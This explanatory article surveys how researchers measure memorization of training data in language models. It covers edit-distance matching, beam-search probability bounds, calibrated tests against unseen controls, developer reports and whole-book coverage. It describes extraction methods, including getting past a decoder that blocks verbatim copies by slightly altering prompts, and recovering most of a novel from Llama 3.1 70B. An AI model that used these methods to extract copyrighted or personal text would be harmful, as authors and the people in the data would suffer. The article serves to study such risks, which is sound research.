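Hamming distance compares the texts position by position and counts the positions where the tokens differ. Levenshtein distance, also called edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The longest common substring is the longest unbroken run that both texts contain. These measures can disagree badly, as a few invented changes to a 50-token suffix show. (The table assumes that no token occurs twice in the suffix.)

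| Change to the output | Hamming distance | Levenshtein distance | Longest common substring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 25th token is wrong | 1 | 1 | 25 tokens |
| An extra token at the start pushes the last one off the end | 50 | 2 | 49 tokens |
| Every fifth token is wrong | 10 | 10 | 4 tokens |
| The two halves have changed places | 50 | 50 | 25 tokens |

Hamming distance is simple but can treat an almost perfect copy as completely different. Levenshtein distance handles that case well and never exceeds the Hamming distance for texts of equal length, so it suits prose with stray punctuation. It works poorly when the output keeps whole sentences but changes their order. The longest common substring helps find long copied runs in a larger output, such as a chatbot's answer, but it can miss a copy with a few changes spread evenly through it.

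The length of the suffix matters as much as the measure. For a suffix to have a probability of 0.001, its tokens need an average probability of 50% if there are ten of them, 87% if there are 50, and 98.6% if there are 500. A good model may well reach 50% per token on ordinary prose it has never seen, so short matches are weak evidence of memorization. But a test that requires 500 exact tokens misses text that the model can reproduce only a paragraph at a time.

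The tester also has to decide which text to compare the output with. The prefix-completion test compares it only with the passage that followed the prefix in training. Cooper and colleagues read high-probability outputs that had failed to match. Most were copies with too many differences in punctuation and formatting to count as matches, but a handful closely matched a different passage of the same book. Searching the whole corpus would find those, but the fast search methods look for exact strings.

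Interest in near copies goes back to *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), in which Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a decoder that blocks exact copies of training text. Before the model adds a token, software checks whether the token would complete a copied passage of a prohibited length, and if so the model must choose another. An exact-match test would therefore find no copies of that length, but the models still produced the memorized text with small changes. Slightly altered prompts, such as ones with different capitalization, got around the filter, and sometimes the original prompt did too.

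### Adding up the near copies

For a greedy output, counting near copies is easy: there is only one output, and the tester measures its distance from the true suffix. With random sampling, many different outputs may be close enough, and any of them could appear. The quantity of interest is the chance that a single attempt produces one of them:

P(near copy | prefix) = the sum of P(v | prefix) over every text v that is within ε edits of the true suffix

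Here ε is the number of edits the tester allows. If ε is zero, the sum has a single term, which is p_z.

Scoring every variant of a suffix with teacher forcing is difficult because there are so many. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has about 1.6 million variants with at most one substitution and 1.25 trillion with at most two. Almost all of them are nonsense with negligible probability, but each would still need a separate pass.

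The tester could instead sample outputs and count how many are close enough to the passage. This gives the right answer on average, but it is slow for passages near the threshold. If near copies have a total probability of 0.001, the tester needs 2,995 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and one is too few to estimate the probability well. With 100,000 outputs, the tester can expect about 100 near copies, give or take ten, which gives the probability to within roughly 10%. Repeating that for 10,000 passages would take a billion outputs.

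Cooper and colleagues use beam search instead, a method that follows several promising texts at once. Their version works as follows:

1. Starting from the prefix, the program keeps up to 20 partial continuations, each with its exact probability under top-k sampling.
2. It extends each one by all 40 tokens that top-k sampling allows, which gives up to 800 candidates.
3. It keeps the 20 most probable candidates, discards the others, and repeats the process for the next token.
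4. At the 50th token it keeps all 800, selects those within ε edits of the true suffix, and adds up their probabilities.

The total is a lower bound, because every text it includes is a near copy with a correctly computed probability, and the search may have missed others. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 random samples. It processes roughly ten times as many tokens as the greedy test, and less than a four-thousandth as many as generating the 100,000 samples.

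The search's lower bound could be far too low if it discarded likely continuations. The search keeps 20 continuations at each step. It can't discard one whose probability stays above 1/21, or about 5%, at every step, since 20 others would have to be at least as probable and the total would exceed 100%. Many extractable passages have no continuation that likely, so for them the support comes from tests, which are encouraging. For one passage tested with Llama 2 7B, the search found 89% of the probability estimated by extensive sampling. On *Winnie the Pooh*, keeping 40 continuations instead of 20 raised the number of extractable passages for Llama 2 70B from 962 to 988 and took nearly twice as long.

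### A passage from *The Great Gatsby*

In *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) illustrate the method with the passage that begins "They were careless people, Tom and Daisy". They gave Llama 1 13B the first 50 tokens and looked at three of its continuations.

| Continuation | Edits from the true suffix | Probability |
|---|---|---|
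| The greedy output, which has an ellipsis in place of the final full stop | 1 | 0.1477 |
| The true suffix | 0 | 0.1431 |
| A third version | 2 | 0.0671 |
| All three together | | 0.3579 |

The standard test counts this passage as not memorized because of an ellipsis. On average, the model produces an exact copy once in seven attempts. The three continuations together have a probability of more than one in three, which is a minimum because there are other near copies. Allowing up to five edits, the beam search found enough of them to raise the total to 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text. By the formula above, a user who wants to be 95% sure of seeing the passage needs 20 attempts for an exact copy, or three for a near copy.

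### How common near copies are

For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, allowing up to five edits in 50 tokens changed the memorization estimate about as much as switching from greedy decoding to probabilities, and doing both changed it more.

| | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy output | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.61% | at least 2.57% |

Cooper and colleagues mostly compare the 2.57% rate, which includes near copies, with a rate of 1.42% for exact matches. The 1.42% comes from the beam search, which sometimes discards the exact text to make room for other continuations. Teacher forcing computes the text's exact probability directly and gives 1.61%, so including near copies raises the rate by a factor of about 1.6 rather than 1.8. All four figures come from the same weights and the same 10,000 passages, and the highest is more than four times the lowest.

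That factor of 1.6 does not hold in general, since the rate for Pythia 12B on the Enron emails rises only from 6.52% to 7.80%. The bigger Pythia models put most of a passage's probability on the exact text, with a median share of 62% for the 12B model against 5% for the 1B model. Llama 2 shows the opposite pattern on *The Great Gatsby*, where the exact text's share falls as the models get larger. In the 70B model, counting near copies adds 1,606 passages to the extractable set, and for 1,289 of them the exact text has a probability of zero.

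In these tests, a probability of zero often reflects a typographical difference rather than a lack of memorization. In one case, the file used for testing and the version the model tended to generate differed by one space after a dash. The exact text had a probability of zero, while near copies had a total probability of 0.777. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the novel. If that is the reason, a publisher who tests a model with its own edition and counts only exact matches could miss most of what the model memorized from another edition.

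### What a looser rule costs

Allowing edits makes it less clear what a match means. One training passage that Hayes and colleagues tested is the Wikipedia article on Yoshihiro Nikawadori, a Japanese handball player. The article gives 1988 as the year he competed at the Olympics, while Pythia 12B's greedy output gives 1984 and is otherwise the same. A rule that allows five edits counts this as a near-verbatim copy, although the model got the most important fact in the passage wrong. Much of the rest is standard wording for articles about athletes, which the model could have learned from thousands of other pages.

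Whether a near match counts as memorization depends on the purpose of the test. A novelist checking for copied text will not care that the model replaced a full stop with an ellipsis. But if the model gets one digit of a phone number wrong, it has produced a different number, and an edit-distance rule would still count it as a leak. For such data, the tester could require an exact match on the sensitive part and allow edits only in the text around it.

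The choice of measure also changes the result, even when researchers are looking for the same thing. Cooper and colleagues scored the same outputs for *Winnie the Pooh* from Llama 2 70B with two measures. One allowed up to five edits. The other was BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many short runs of words two texts share, with the cut-off of 0.75 that Ippolito and colleagues had chosen by reading examples. The edit rule found 895 extractable passages and BLEU found 1,012, with 889 in common. The researchers read the outputs on which the two disagreed and judged all of them to be near copies that one measure had missed. The edit rule missed some because line breaks and dashes used up the five edits, and BLEU missed others because of the book's invented words. So neither measure was too loose for this book, and the five-edit limit was slightly too strict.

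That judgement relies on people reading the outputs, which is practical for a hundred passages but not for a whole corpus. It also doesn't carry over to text full of names, dates and standard phrases, where five edits can turn one true statement into another. Testers can avoid picking a single limit by reporting the rate at every limit from zero to five edits, as Cooper and colleagues do for OLMo 2. Readers can then choose the rate that fits how exact a match they need.

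## Comparison with text the model never saw

The tests described so far count a passage as memorized if a model reproduces it or gives it a high enough probability. But a capable model can also produce text that it never trained on. After training on thousands of software licences and articles about athletes, it can often guess how a new one continues. If a model would complete a passage whether or not it had trained on it, the completion isn't evidence that it memorized the passage. Newer models are better at guessing, so a rising extraction rate might not mean that models are memorizing more.

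### Deleting passages and training again

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested whether a model can complete passages that were removed from its training data. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every document and checked whether greedy decoding gave the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 passages. The researchers deleted every exact occurrence of those 50-token passages, about 0.05% of the corpus, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages.

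The passages themselves suggest that this is weaker support for the objection than it sounds. One comes from a genealogy site and includes the question "What is the Irish McSweeney family crest and coat of arms?" The site has the same text for other surnames, so deleting the McSweeney version leaves the wording in the corpus. Liu and colleagues picked a few of the surviving passages at random and searched the original corpus for text within 20 edits of each. They found a near-copy every time.

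They also tried stricter deletion rules. The strictest removed any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a listed passage. The model trained on what was left completed only about 1% of the passages, mostly patterns that anyone could continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. This rule deleted 31% of the corpus, so the new model may also have been slightly worse at predicting text. The researchers found no case of a model producing a distinctive passage on its own. However, their largest model is small by current standards, and their 25-token suffixes are half the usual length.

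The 40% is not a false-positive rate, the rate at which a test declares unseen text memorized, because Liu and colleagues retested only passages that the first model had already completed. Such passages are much more repetitive than ordinary text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the deletion experiment with a small OLMo 2 model, notes that the passages the model could complete included many licences and other boilerplate. A model would be far less likely to complete a passage drawn at random from unseen text.

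A second experiment shows that a model can learn a text even when an exact search of its training data would not find it. Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 250 tokens and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each, for example by replacing tokens at random or switching letters between upper and lower case. They trained existing models further on the damaged versions alone. Even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce one of the texts exactly after training on versions in which about half the tokens were random. A developer who searched that training data for long exact matches would find none and might wrongly report that the model had never seen the text.

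In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues reply that near-copies of a text should count as training data. On that view, a model that completes a deleted passage because it trained on a near-copy has memorized the passage, and the 40% is not evidence against extraction tests. They present this as a criticism of Liu and colleagues, but the two groups disagree less than this suggests, because Liu and colleagues themselves found the near-copies and mainly criticized the practice of defining training data by exact overlap.

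Counting near-copies doesn't rule out correct guesses. A model can correctly continue a sequence of Roman numerals, a sum or a stock phrase without having seen that text in training. To allow for guessing, the tester needs to know how often the model produces similar text that it certainly never saw.

### Setting a threshold with controls

*TRAP* (2026), a paper on private data in language models, describes definitions of memorization as comparisons between the probability a model gives a text and some reference. The definitions differ in the reference and in the rule for deciding whether a text counts as memorized. The reference can be another model, as when researchers subtracted what GPT-2 could complete from what GPT-J could. Cooper and colleagues instead use the same model and compare each tested passage with matched controls, which are texts of the same kind that were not in the training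 data.

Earlier researchers had sometimes run such comparisons as a check. Hayes and colleagues, for instance, found that models reproduced unseen text much less often than training text, but they didn't use the result to decide which passages to count. Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a decision rule, which they call a conformal test:

1. The tester selects N controls in the same way as the passages to be tested, with the same source, format and length.
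2. Before looking at any scores, the tester fixes the model, the prompts, the way of sampling and the score, and chooses the highest acceptable false-positive rate, α.
3. The tester scores every control, for example by its generation probability.
4. The tester multiplies α by N + 1 and rounds down to a whole number K. The threshold is the K-th highest control score.
5. The tester scores each passage in the same way and declares it memorized only if its score is above the threshold. A tie doesn't count.

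If the model never saw a tested passage and the controls match it well, the passage's score is one more draw from the same distribution as the control scores. It is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 scores, and its chance of landing in the top K is K ÷ (N + 1), which is at most α. This holds for any distribution of scores, and ties can only lower the chance.

Suppose a tester has 19 controls and sets a false-positive rate of 10%. K is then 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the threshold is the second-highest control score. If the three highest control scores are 0.04, 0.003 and 0.0008, the threshold is 0.003. The tester can also compute a p-value for each passage, which is the share of the 20 scores (19 controls plus the passage itself) that are at least as high as the passage's own.

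| Tested passage | Generation probability | Controls at least as high | p-value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0 | 1/20 = 5% | Memorized |
| B | 0.01 | 1 | 2/20 = 10% | Memorized |
| C | 0.003 | 2 | 3/20 = 15% | No claim |
| D | 0.0005 | 3 | 4/20 = 20% | No claim |

At a false-positive rate of 5%, K falls to 1 and only passage A passes. At 1%, K rounds down to zero, so no passage can pass, however high its score. For any passage to pass, the tester would need at least 99 controls at a rate of 1% and 999 at 0.1%.

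Researchers usually aim for very low false positive rates. According to Cooper, the standard view in the field is that wrongly declaring a text memorized does much more harm than failing to detect one that was memorized.

### OLMo 2 on old and new Wikipedia entries

Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They drew 5,000 training passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the model's training data ends, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to produce the next 10 or 50.

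With greedy decoding, the model completed 377 of the 10-token suffixes from the training passages, or 7.54%. It also completed 91 from the controls, which were not in its training data. The p-value formula gives a false-positive rate of (91 + 1) ÷ 5,001, or 1.84%. Guessing alone would produce about a quarter as many matches as the model produced on the training passages. The comparison doesn't identify which of the 377 were guesses, but someone who tested only training passages would have attributed all of them to memorization.

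With 50-token suffixes, the model completed 37 of the training passages (0.74%) and one control, a false-positive rate of 0.04%. But that control contained text from before the cutoff.

Generation probabilities let the tester choose the false-positive rate by setting a threshold, which isn't possible with greedy decoding because it gives only a yes or a no. Cooper and colleagues computed these probabilities for top-k sampling (k = 40) and set the false-positive rate at 0.1% for both lengths, which makes the threshold the fifth-highest of the 5,000 control scores. Their "calibrated memorization rate" is the share of training passages above the threshold minus the 0.1% false-positive rate.

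| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages completed by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate of greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above the threshold | 1.16% | 2.74% |
| Calibrated memorization rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The 10-token suffix gives ten times the raw rate of the 50-token suffix but less than half the calibrated rate. The raw rate is higher because 10 tokens are easier to get right than 50, whether or not the model saw the text. The calibrated rate is lower because some unseen 10-token suffixes are almost certain, such as the rest of a long official name. To exclude nearly all of these, the tester has to set the probability threshold at 0.95, which requires an average of 99.5% per token. Hardly any unseen text stays that predictable over 50 tokens,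 so the threshold drops to about one in 112,000, an average of 79% per token.

Suppose a model has memorized a passage fairly well and gives each token a probability of 95%. The first 10 tokens together have a probability of 60%, which is below the 95% threshold for that length, so the passage doesn't count as memorized. All 50 tokens together have a probability of only 7.7%, but the passage now counts because this is more than 8,000 times the threshold for 50 tokens. The results differ because the longer test includes more tokens on which the model can do better than guessing.

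Cooper and colleagues repeated the test at every suffix length from 1 to 50 tokens. At one token, greedy decoding was right for 65% of the training passages and 58% of the controls, so a test at that length would measure almost only prediction. The gap was widest at three tokens, about ten percentage points, but the model also completed about 22% of the controls at that length.

The calibrated rate still depends on the false-positive rate the tester allows. For 50-token suffixes, it is 2.64% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 9% at 1%, and about 18% at 10%. Allowing more false positives picks up passages that the model has memorized only weakly, but it makes each individual claim less certain. At the 10% setting, about 28% of the training passages pass, but we would expect 10% to pass even if the model had seen none of them. A calibrated rate is therefore hard to interpret without its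 false-positive rate.

The earlier beam-search tests of the same model used a fixed threshold of 0.001. That is more than 100 times higher than the threshold the controls require here, so it was stricter than necessary for 50 tokens of Wikipedia.

Comparison with the controls partly addresses the concern that larger models only seem to memorize more because they guess better. Better guessing also raises the controls' scores, which raises the threshold. Cooper and colleagues compared three sizes of OLMo 2, this time sampling from the full vocabulary and leaving out controls that contained older text. At a false-positive rate of 0.08%, the calibrated rate was 2.74% for the 7B model, 3.68% for the 13B and 3.70% for the 32B. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the calibrated rates were 7.62%, 9.08% and 11.38%. Better guessing therefore does not fully explain the increase with size, although the 13B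 and 32B models are indistinguishable at the 0.08% false-positive rate.

### Procedures that succeed on any text

Controls also expose tests that a model can pass on text it never saw. Cooper and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data word for word, and it did so for 70.1% of them. It also repeated 70.6% of 3,000 passages it had never seen, so the result is not evidence of memorization. Without that comparison, a careless tester could report the 70.1% as a memorization rate.

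The researchers who extracted text from GPT-2 in 2020 noticed that their definition of extraction also covered prompts that include a passage and ask the model to repeat it, so they used only short prompts. Matched controls make this restriction unnecessary. The request to repeat a passage raises the scores of controls as much as those of training passages, so the threshold rises and no passage exceeds it.

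The compression-ratio test's success with the basketball player's remark showed that it has the same weakness in a less obvious form. The original checks of the test produced no false positives, but they covered only Pythia models, while the main results are for other models. The checks also used news sentences, which are a poor match for famous quotations. The remark is a closer match, but we would need many such remarks to estimate how often the search succeeds on unseen text.

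*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, another recent paper, counts runs of as few as five words as evidence of memorization. Cooper objects to this measure. A model could easily write a five-word phrase like "two cups on the table" without copying anyone. The paper did not run the usual checks on unseen text, so nobody knows how many of its matches are of this kind.

*Are Samples Extracted From Large Language Models Memorized?*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, finds that extraction methods that identify more samples as memorized also tend to have higher false-positive rates. At the same false-positive rate, some methods that need a lot of computation extract less than simple ones do. The choices discussed earlier, such as allowing more edits, trying more prompts and making more attempts, all raise the number of hits, but they can also do so for text the model never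 saw. Controls using unseen text are therefore needed to measure how much of the increase is real memorization.

When controls are unavailable, researchers rely on the length of the match. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), for example, counts only near-verbatim passages long enough that memorization is by far the most plausible explanation. The Wikipedia results support this approach for ordinary prose, since the model completed almost no unseen 50-token suffixes. The approach is less reliable for licences, web templates and lists, which can stay predictable for much longer.

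### Contaminated and mismatched controls

A control may contain text the model has seen, because a Wikipedia entry from 2024 can quote or reuse older text. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 controls did. Ten of these were among the highest-scoring controls, where they push up the threshold. At the strictest possible setting, a false-positive rate of 0.02%, the highest-scoring control sets the threshold, and the calibrated rate for 50-token suffixes was 0.44%. Removing the 12 controls raised that rate to 3.06%. The 2.64% in the table is too low because it comes from the set that still included them.

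Contamination of this kind leads the tester to miss memorized text, which is the safer mistake if false claims are the main concern. Cleaning the controls risks false claims of memorization, because a tester who examines only the high-scoring controls and removes any that resemble older text may discard phrases that are merely common and so set the threshold too low. Cooper and colleagues point out that nearly every control would count as contaminated for suffixes of one or two tokens, and they left the controls uncleaned when they compared suffix lengths.

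Poor matching is more worrying, because it can produce false claims of memorization. If the controls are harder to predict than the tested passages would be without memorization, the threshold is too low, and the actual false-positive rate is higher than the stated one. Choosing controls by a cutoff date makes this more likely. An entry from 2022 may describe events that hundreds of other pages in the training data also cover, so the model can get names and dates right without having memorized the entry. An entry from 2024 is more likely to describe things the model knows nothing about. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from knowing facts rather than memorizing a particular text. This probably matters more for 10-token suffixes, which a single name can fill, than for 50-token ones. Liu and colleagues cite work that found similar mismatches in the standard test sets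 for membership inference, the task of deciding whether a text was in a model's training data.

Sometimes no unseen text is a good match for the training text. Arthur Conan Doyle will not write another Sherlock Holmes story, as Cooper and colleagues note, so a tester would have to use other mysteries or general English prose and report that choice. Matching a whole novel is also difficult because its passages are not independent samples.

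Even with well-matched controls, the stated false-positive rate is an average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a stated rate of 0.1%, the true rate exceeds 0.1% for 44% of possible sets and is at most 0.18% for 95% of them. The rate also applies to each passage separately, so a publisher who tests 5,000 passages that a model never saw should expect about five false claims. The publisher would need about 100,000 controls to guarantee at most a 5% chance of making any false claims. A long list of passages identified as memorized can therefore be mostly correct and still contain a few mistakes.

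Controls don't reveal memorization that a test misses, so OLMo 2 may also have memorized some of the other 97% of the passages. A different prompt, or a score that counts near copies, might put some of them above the threshold, but the tester would have to make the same change for the controls.

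## Random samples of training data and whole books

The calibrated rate of 2.64% for OLMo 2 is an average over 5,000 random Wikipedia passages. A model could reach it by memorizing a little of every entry or almost all of a few. The average doesn't distinguish between the two, so it is of little use for learning about one particular text.

### How an average hides a few books

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 books of equal length, and a model has memorized very different shares of them.

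| Books | Share of each book memorized | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 very popular ones | 90% | 0.18 percentage points |
| 180 fairly popular ones | 20% | 0.36 percentage points |
| 9,800 others | 0.1% | 0.10 percentage points |
| All 10,000 | | 0.64% |

A developer who tests random passages will report about 0.6%, which is correct overall but six times too high for a typical book and 140 times too low for the 20 most popular ones. The developer won't see this in the sample, because only about ten of 5,000 random passages will come from the 20 popular books, and most of those ten will come from different books. Sampling whole books at random is no better, since a sample of 100 books has an 82% chance of including none of the 20.

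Real corpora are skewed too. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports a test of Comma, a model whose full training corpus the researchers could search. They took 1,000 prompts from the corpus, had Comma continue each one about ten times, and counted how often it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly.

| Copies of the passage in the corpus | Prompts | Share of attempts that gave an exact copy | Share of all exact copies |
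|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 938 | 0.9% | 39% |
| 2 to 9 | 36 | 1.1% | 2% |
| 10 or more | 26 | 48.5% | 59% |

Overall, 2.15% of the attempts gave an exact copy, and 26 of the 1,000 prompts produced well over half of those copies. Because so few prompts produced most of the copies, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 1.35% to 3.01%.

A developer can make such an estimate more precise by testing more of the repeated passages and weighting the results by how common each group is in the corpus, as Meta did for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, reproduced 1.13% of the tested text at a length of 50 tokens and 3.91% at a length of 1,000. The weights are essential, because the Comma researchers would have reported 16.8% if they had tested equal numbers of passages from their three groups and averaged the results without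 weights.

### What developers publish

Google has tested most of its open-weight Gemma models in roughly the same way. For the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), it sampled "a large portion of training data distributed uniformly across different corpora" and ran the prefix-completion test with 50-token prefixes and suffixes. It counted exact matches, and also counted a suffix as approximately memorized if the output was within an edit distance of 10%, or five edits.

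The phrase "uniformly across different corpora" could mean that every passage has the same chance of selection, or that the tester takes equal numbers of passages from each source. Suppose web pages make up 90% of the data and have a memorization rate of 0.01%, while code makes up 10% and has a rate of 0.1%. The first method gives an average of 0.019%, and the second gives 0.055%, almost three times as high. Google probably meant the first, since *Gemma 2* (2024), whose method the later report follows, describes a uniform sample of the entire dataset.

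Google found that the Gemma 3 models memorized much less than its earlier models, but it published the rates only as bars on a logarithmic chart. It did report that approximate memorization was roughly 24 times as common as exact memorization, so a test that counted only exact matches would have missed about 96% of what Google classed as memorized. For the first Gemma models, allowing near copies raised the total by only about 50%, according to *Gemma* (2024). The change could mean that newer models make small mistakes where older ones copied exactly. But Google reports no rate for unseen text, so some of the near copies may be web templates and other text that a model could have guessed.

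Google also ran the memorized outputs through an automated service that looks for personal information. The service flags anything that might be personal, whatever the context, so it produces many false alarms, yet it flagged nothing for any Gemma 3 model. This is good evidence that the outputs it checked contained no personal information, but there may not have been many of them. If a million prompts had yielded 1,000 memorized outputs, a clean result would still be compatible with an underlying rate of up to three in 1,000. The check also skipped any output that didn't count as memorized, such as one with a correct phone number and six mistakes in the surrounding text.

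*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports similar findings for Google's commercial models, with lower rates than before and no personal information in the memorized outputs. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the newest in the open series, gives no rate and mentions only that Google filtered the training data to reduce "the risk of recitation".

Two other reports from 2026 do include tests, but each uses its own measure. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) gave a multilingual European model the first half of each of 965 training documents and scored how much its continuation overlapped with the second half. The average overlap was low, but a few documents scored very high, mostly code and parallel translations. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a corpus of European Portuguese and a test of AMALIA, a model trained on it. In over 99% of samples, AMALIA matched at most six words before it departed from the original.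 The researchers call this minimal memorization. They may well be right, but any memorized documents would be in the remaining 1% or less, and other developers report a rate of roughly 1% when they count exact 50-token copies.

### Which comparisons these figures allow

The safest comparison is between models trained on the same data and tested on the same passages. AMALIA's developers built it by further training an existing model, EuroLLM, on the Portuguese corpus, and the two models scored similarly on the test. This similarity is better evidence that the extra training caused little memorization than AMALIA's scores alone.

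Memorization rates are hard to compare across model sizes when the models were trained on different amounts of data. Google found almost no difference in memorization rate between the Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, while the 1-billion-parameter model memorized less. But it trained the 1-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion, and the 27-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion. If each rate refers to the model's own training data, the largest model would have memorized about 3.5 times as much text as the 4-billion-parameter model at nearly the same rate. The 1-billion-parameter model's lower rate could also come partly from its training data rather than its size.

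Comparisons between model families depend on whose training data is sampled. Google compared two of its older models, PaLM and PaLM 2, on text that both had trained on. When it tried the same comparison with the first Gemma models, their memorization rates looked much lower than PaLM's, because Gemma's training data had little in common with PaLM's. When it sampled Gemma's own training data instead, the rates were comparable. Both tests are valid, but the first measures how much of PaLM's data each model can reproduce, while the second measures how much of its own data each can reproduce. Figures from Meta and Google differ in both data and method, so they don't show which company's models memorize more.

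### A rate of zero

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training to limit how much any one sequence can affect the model. Google used the same mixture of training data as for Gemma 2, so the two models are unusually easy to compare. Google tested VaultGemma on about a million passages and detected no memorization, exact or approximate, whereas every earlier Gemma model had shown some.

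Finding no memorized passages in a random sample of a million means the true rate is probably below three in a million. But the corpus has 13 trillion tokens, or about 130 billion passages of 100 tokens each, so at three in a million the model could have memorized 390,000 of them.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on the kind of passages most likely to be memorized. They used 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in The Pile and have only one continuation there. VaultGemma completed about 1,100 of them (7.6%) exactly.

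| Model | Exact match | Within 10% edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

The repetition matters because the privacy guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens separately and treats two copies of a text as unrelated sequences. So the result doesn't contradict Google's guarantee or its finding of zero memorization. Some of the 7.6% may be guesses, since Diwan and colleagues didn't test comparable unseen text and outsiders cannot check whether these passages were in VaultGemma's training data. But not all of it can be guesses, because in one case VaultGemma received the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of random-looking characters that identifies a file, and produced the second half.

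A finding of no memorization is more convincing if the tester chose texts that the model was likely to memorize. *Apertus* (2025) inserted passages from old books into an open model's training data up to 128 times and found no memorization even of the most repeated ones.

### Sliding a window along a book

These averages don't show how much of a particular book a model has memorized. To measure that, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* tests whole books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. The software takes the first 100 tokens of a book, uses the first 50 as a prefix and the other 50 as a suffix, and computes the probability that the model generates the suffix when given the prefix. It then moves forward ten characters and repeats until the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby*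 has 270,870 characters, which gives about 27,000 overlapping 100-token windows.

The windows overlap so heavily because outsiders don't know how the developer split the book into sequences for training, and a passage may be easier to extract from some starting points than from others. The researchers summarise the results as coverage:

coverage(τ) = (characters that lie in at least one suffix with a probability of τ or more) ÷ (characters in the book)

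In most of their tests, τ is 0.1%. This threshold appears conservative, because in tests on books published after training, almost all the text that reached it was copyright notices and well-known quotations.

Coverage can be much higher than the share of windows that pass. A 50-token suffix is roughly 200 characters long, so about 20 suffixes contain any given character, and the character counts as covered if just one of them passes. If every twentieth window passed, coverage would be close to 100%, although only 5% of the windows had passed. In practice, passing windows tend to cluster, which makes the gap smaller, but coverage is still not directly comparable with a rate for random passages.

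### 200 books and 14 models

The researchers tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. They drew 100 of the books at random from Books3 and chose the other 100, including bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

Llama 3.1 70B reproduces about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 at the 0.1% threshold. For 200,000 books, 0.6% is as much text as 1,200 average books contain. Coverage varied widely between books. It was below 2% for most of the 200 books, above 10% for many others, and about 96.3% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

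The estimate depends as much on the model as on the book. The training data for all three models in the next table included Books3, which contains both novels.

| Model | Book | Coverage at τ = 1% | Coverage at τ = 10% | Coverage at τ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
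| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Popularity explains some of the spread, presumably because popular books are quoted and copied more often online, but it doesn't explain the differences between models. *The Alchemist*, one of the randomly drawn books, had 49.1% coverage in Llama 3.1 70B but only 5.8% in Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% in DeepSeek V1 67B, two Chinese models of similar size. Among Llama models of similar size, newer versions usually memorized more of a given book.

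A model can have memorized much of a text even when coverage with a 50-token prefix is low. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with a 50-token prefix to nearly 80% with 800 tokens of context.

Coverage also doesn't prove that the developer trained on the book itself. Microsoft didn't train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, yet the model could reproduce four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. All four were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, that the model had probably learned from other sources.

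*Memorization* (2025) reports a different test, in which Llama models wrote long continuations and the researchers measured how similar these were to the original books. Llama 3 70B showed the strongest memorization, which fits the coverage results. But the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 scored highest on two books that the online library Project Gutenberg added after the models' training. It could hardly have memorized those books, so the similarity scores also reflect something else, perhaps a more fitting style.

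### Generating a whole book

High coverage doesn't guarantee that anyone can extract the whole book in one continuous run, because the test supplies the true text again before every suffix. Someone using the test to extract a book would already need about half of it. So the researchers tried to generate all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B by supplying only the start of the text.

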